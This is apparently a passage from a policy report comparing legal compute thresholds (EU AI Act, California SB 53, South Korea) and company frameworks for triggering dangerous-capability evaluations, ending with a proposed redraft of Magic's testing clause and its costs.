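The benefits of qualifying are limited too. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* exempts a company with a similarly safe model from arranging independent evaluations for that risk and from giving outside evaluators free access after release, but the company must still run its own evaluations. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete everything it had skipped. Six months is a long time to leave a possibly dangerous model on sale, but the deadline does limit the delay.

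METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the European code, also includes a presumption in the opposite direction. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because their models might have reached a dangerous level in biology. A company using the template presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached that level, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, indicates otherwise. This suits a developer behind the frontier because it can use the leaders' expensive work without waiting for anyone to prove that a model is dangerous, and the threshold does not move as its competitors progress.

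In a revision that November, METR said the lighter tests should take place at every doubling of effective compute, after each stage of further training, and before a model gets new tools or a wider group of users. A tenfold scale-up contains three doublings, so a company would test at least three times along the way instead of discovering a new ability only at the end.

### Triggers in law

A company cannot amend a statute the way it can amend its own framework. The European Union, California and South Korea all use training compute to decide which developers have duties concerning severe risks.

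| | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can widen or change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | The Commission can designate a model below the threshold and amend the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the duty to publish a framework | The legislature |
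| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, set by decree | The law's other duties, such as those for high-impact AI, do not depend on compute | The government, by amending the decree |

The European rule combines a fixed threshold with a moving one. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This moving threshold is worded almost like the Seoul commitments and has the same weakness, since a developer that stays behind the most advanced models never reaches it. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities above 10²⁵ training operations, a threshold regulators can check. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it has. It is then up to the developer to argue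 that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, whereas under Magic's policy an outsider would have to show that a model had passed the threshold.

The Commission can now enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that keeping a model in-house may not avoid the Act. That could matter to Magic, which has trained models without releasing them.

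Magic's known models are nevertheless probably too small to trigger the European presumption. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so Magic's larger 2026 model, at about five times that, took about 1.6 × 10²⁴. That is a sixth of the European threshold and a sixtieth of the Californian and Korean ones. On Magic's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the European threshold of 10²⁵, although further training may have pushed the finished model above it. CAISI found that model about as capable overall as GPT-5, for which OpenAI had turned on stronger biological safeguards. A compute threshold can therefore miss a model that deserves a biology test, and will miss more as training becomes more efficient.

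Cohere is the only one of the four listed as a signatory in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies to Cohere only if one of its models counts as posing systemic risk, and Cohere does not appear to have published the training compute figures that would settle this. If one did, Cohere would have to do much of what its own framework rejects. It would have to define measurable capability tiers for dangers such as biological weapons, including at least one tier its model had not reached, and estimate when it would reach the next tier.

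California requires a published framework only from developers that meet both its revenue condition and its compute condition of 10²⁶ operations. Developers that meet only the compute condition have lighter duties. Naver easily meets the revenue condition, but its models probably fall well short of the compute condition. Naver is probably also below the threshold for the Korean safety duty, which requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Its services can still fall under the Korean rules on high-impact AI, the part of the law that its 2026 framework reflects. G42's best-known recent model, K2 Think, is a further-trained version of another developer's model, and there is no sign that G42 has trained a model of its own using close to 10²⁶ operations.

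No law clearly requires any of the four companies to test for dangerous capabilities, so for now their own frameworks matter more than the statutes.

### How many models a compute threshold catches

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly the number would grow. They started with two estimates of annual growth in total AI compute, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of total compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

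| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

By April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ operations and two had passed 10²⁶. The forecasts may be too low because their database covers only notable models, omitting many smaller ones. They may also overstate the number of regulated models, since some developers will never offer theirs in Europe or the United States.

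A relative threshold is attractive to a regulator with limited staff because it covers a steady number of companies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter assumed that it would cover only five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the European Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

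The Commission has moved slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In May the Council and Parliament adopted amendments to the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes these amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards.

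If the threshold rose with the frontier, a developer might again never reach it. Kumar and Manning cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the compute used for frontier models. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is 17 to 20 months behind the leaders' uses a tenth as much compute. A developer that stayed two years behind would never reach a threshold set at a tenth of the leaders' compute, however large its models became, but it would eventually pass a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

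Regulators could instead keep the fixed threshold and vary the duties it triggers. Every developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ training operations could run a few cheap hazard tests and report the results. The AI Office could then reserve close supervision for the most capable models and any others with worrying results. It cannot supervise 165 models closely, but it could probably read a short report on each.

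### Magic's clause, redrafted

Magic's 50% clause is the best of the four companies' clauses to redraft, because it contains a fixed score and a promise to stop if evaluations are not ready. The version below adds a biology score, a date, an outside judge, publication and a rule for changing benchmarks. It names METR as the judge only as an example; any qualified organisation that agreed could do the job.

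> 1. At the end of every training stage, we will test our most capable model on the 612-problem release of LiveCodeBench and on BioLP-Bench. We will test a version that does not refuse requests, in whichever mode scores highest, and average the results of single attempts.
> 2. We will evaluate the model for all four dangers if it scores at least 50% on LiveCodeBench or 20% on BioLP-Bench, or if we have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. We will finish these evaluations before we release the model or start a larger training run.
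> 3. Whatever the scores, we will complete these evaluations on our most capable model by 30 June 2027 and at least once every 12 months after that.
> 4. We will give METR the scores, the test logs and access to the model, and METR will decide whether point 2 applies. If it has not decided within 15 working days, point 2 applies.
> 5. We will publish the scores, the settings and METR's decision within 30 working days of the test, whether or not we release the model.
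> 6. If a benchmark is saturated, its maintainer withdraws it, or METR finds its scores unreliable, we will replace it within 90 days. METR will set the new threshold at the score that a model at the old threshold would get on the new test. The old threshold applies until then.
> 7. Changes to this clause take effect 90 days after we publish them and do not cancel an evaluation already due.

The biology threshold of 20% equals GPT-4o's score on BioLP-Bench and is about half the average expert's. Running the two benchmarks would take an engineer a few days at most, plus some extra training to produce a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The larger expense is the evaluation that follows, because most serious new models would exceed at least one threshold. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If two specialists worked that long on each of Magic's four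 dangers, at an assumed $1,500 a day each, the total would be $240,000, or 6% of the roughly $4 million that Magic spent on its larger 2026 training run. A trial with human participants would cost more. Magic would also have to delay its next larger run by about a month, unless it prepared the tests while the previous model was still training.

A backstop date requires an evaluation whatever the company's lag or benchmark scores, so it also covers a model whose dangerous abilities those two tests miss. It adds no cost in a year when the scores have already triggered an evaluation. For a company with weak models, it means spending up to $240,000 a year on tests that will probably find nothing. The company could spend less by letting the judge waive the most expensive parts if automated hazard tests give very low scores. A six-month interval, as in METR's template, would be safer but could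 double the cost.

An outside judge would stop the company from choosing which checkpoint and mode to test and how to interpret the results. The European code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the company financially or take its direction on conclusions, so a small firm that earned most of its income from Magic would be a poor choice. Checking the logs might take three days per test, which would cost about $18,000 a year for four tests at the same daily rate. The possible delay of 15 working days may matter more to a start-up than the fee, and so may the security risk of giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. If the judge resigned or ran out of staff, a fair rule would give the company 20 working days to find a replacement through a public call, the same period that the European code uses for finding evaluators. Point 2 would apply in the meantime.

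Publishing a table of scores costs almost nothing, but it reveals how good the company's unreleased models are, which could help competitors or disappoint investors. This is a modest sacrifice for Magic, because it has already announced that its base model outperformed every public one at predicting text. The detailed results of the biology evaluations can stay private, since the clause requires the company to publish only the benchmark scores, the settings and the decision.

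**The replacement rule.** A fixed threshold can remain useful for some time after the leaders saturate a test, because a test on which they score 90% can still show whether a follower has passed 50%. When the test needs replacing, the company risks postponing its trigger if it keeps the same percentage on a harder test. Suppose a model at the old threshold has a capability of 130 on Epoch AI's index, and the new benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. Under the index's formula, the model's predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 8%. Keeping the threshold at 50% would raise the trigger by 25 index points and postpone testing by about 21 months at the recent rate of progress.

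To find the equivalent score, the judge would run several older models on both tests. These should preferably be open-weight, because companies withdraw closed models from sale. This might take an engineer a week or two for each replacement test. A score as low as 8% is hard to measure precisely, because its standard error on 100 problems would be nearly three percentage points. The judge should therefore choose a test only somewhat harder than the old one.

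The main drawback of the 90-day notice for amendments is that it reduces the company's flexibility. If Magic discovered that a threshold was unreasonably low, it would have to run the extra tests for another three months. Magic could reasonably exempt changes that bring testing forward, since outsiders need the warning only when a company wants to test later or less.
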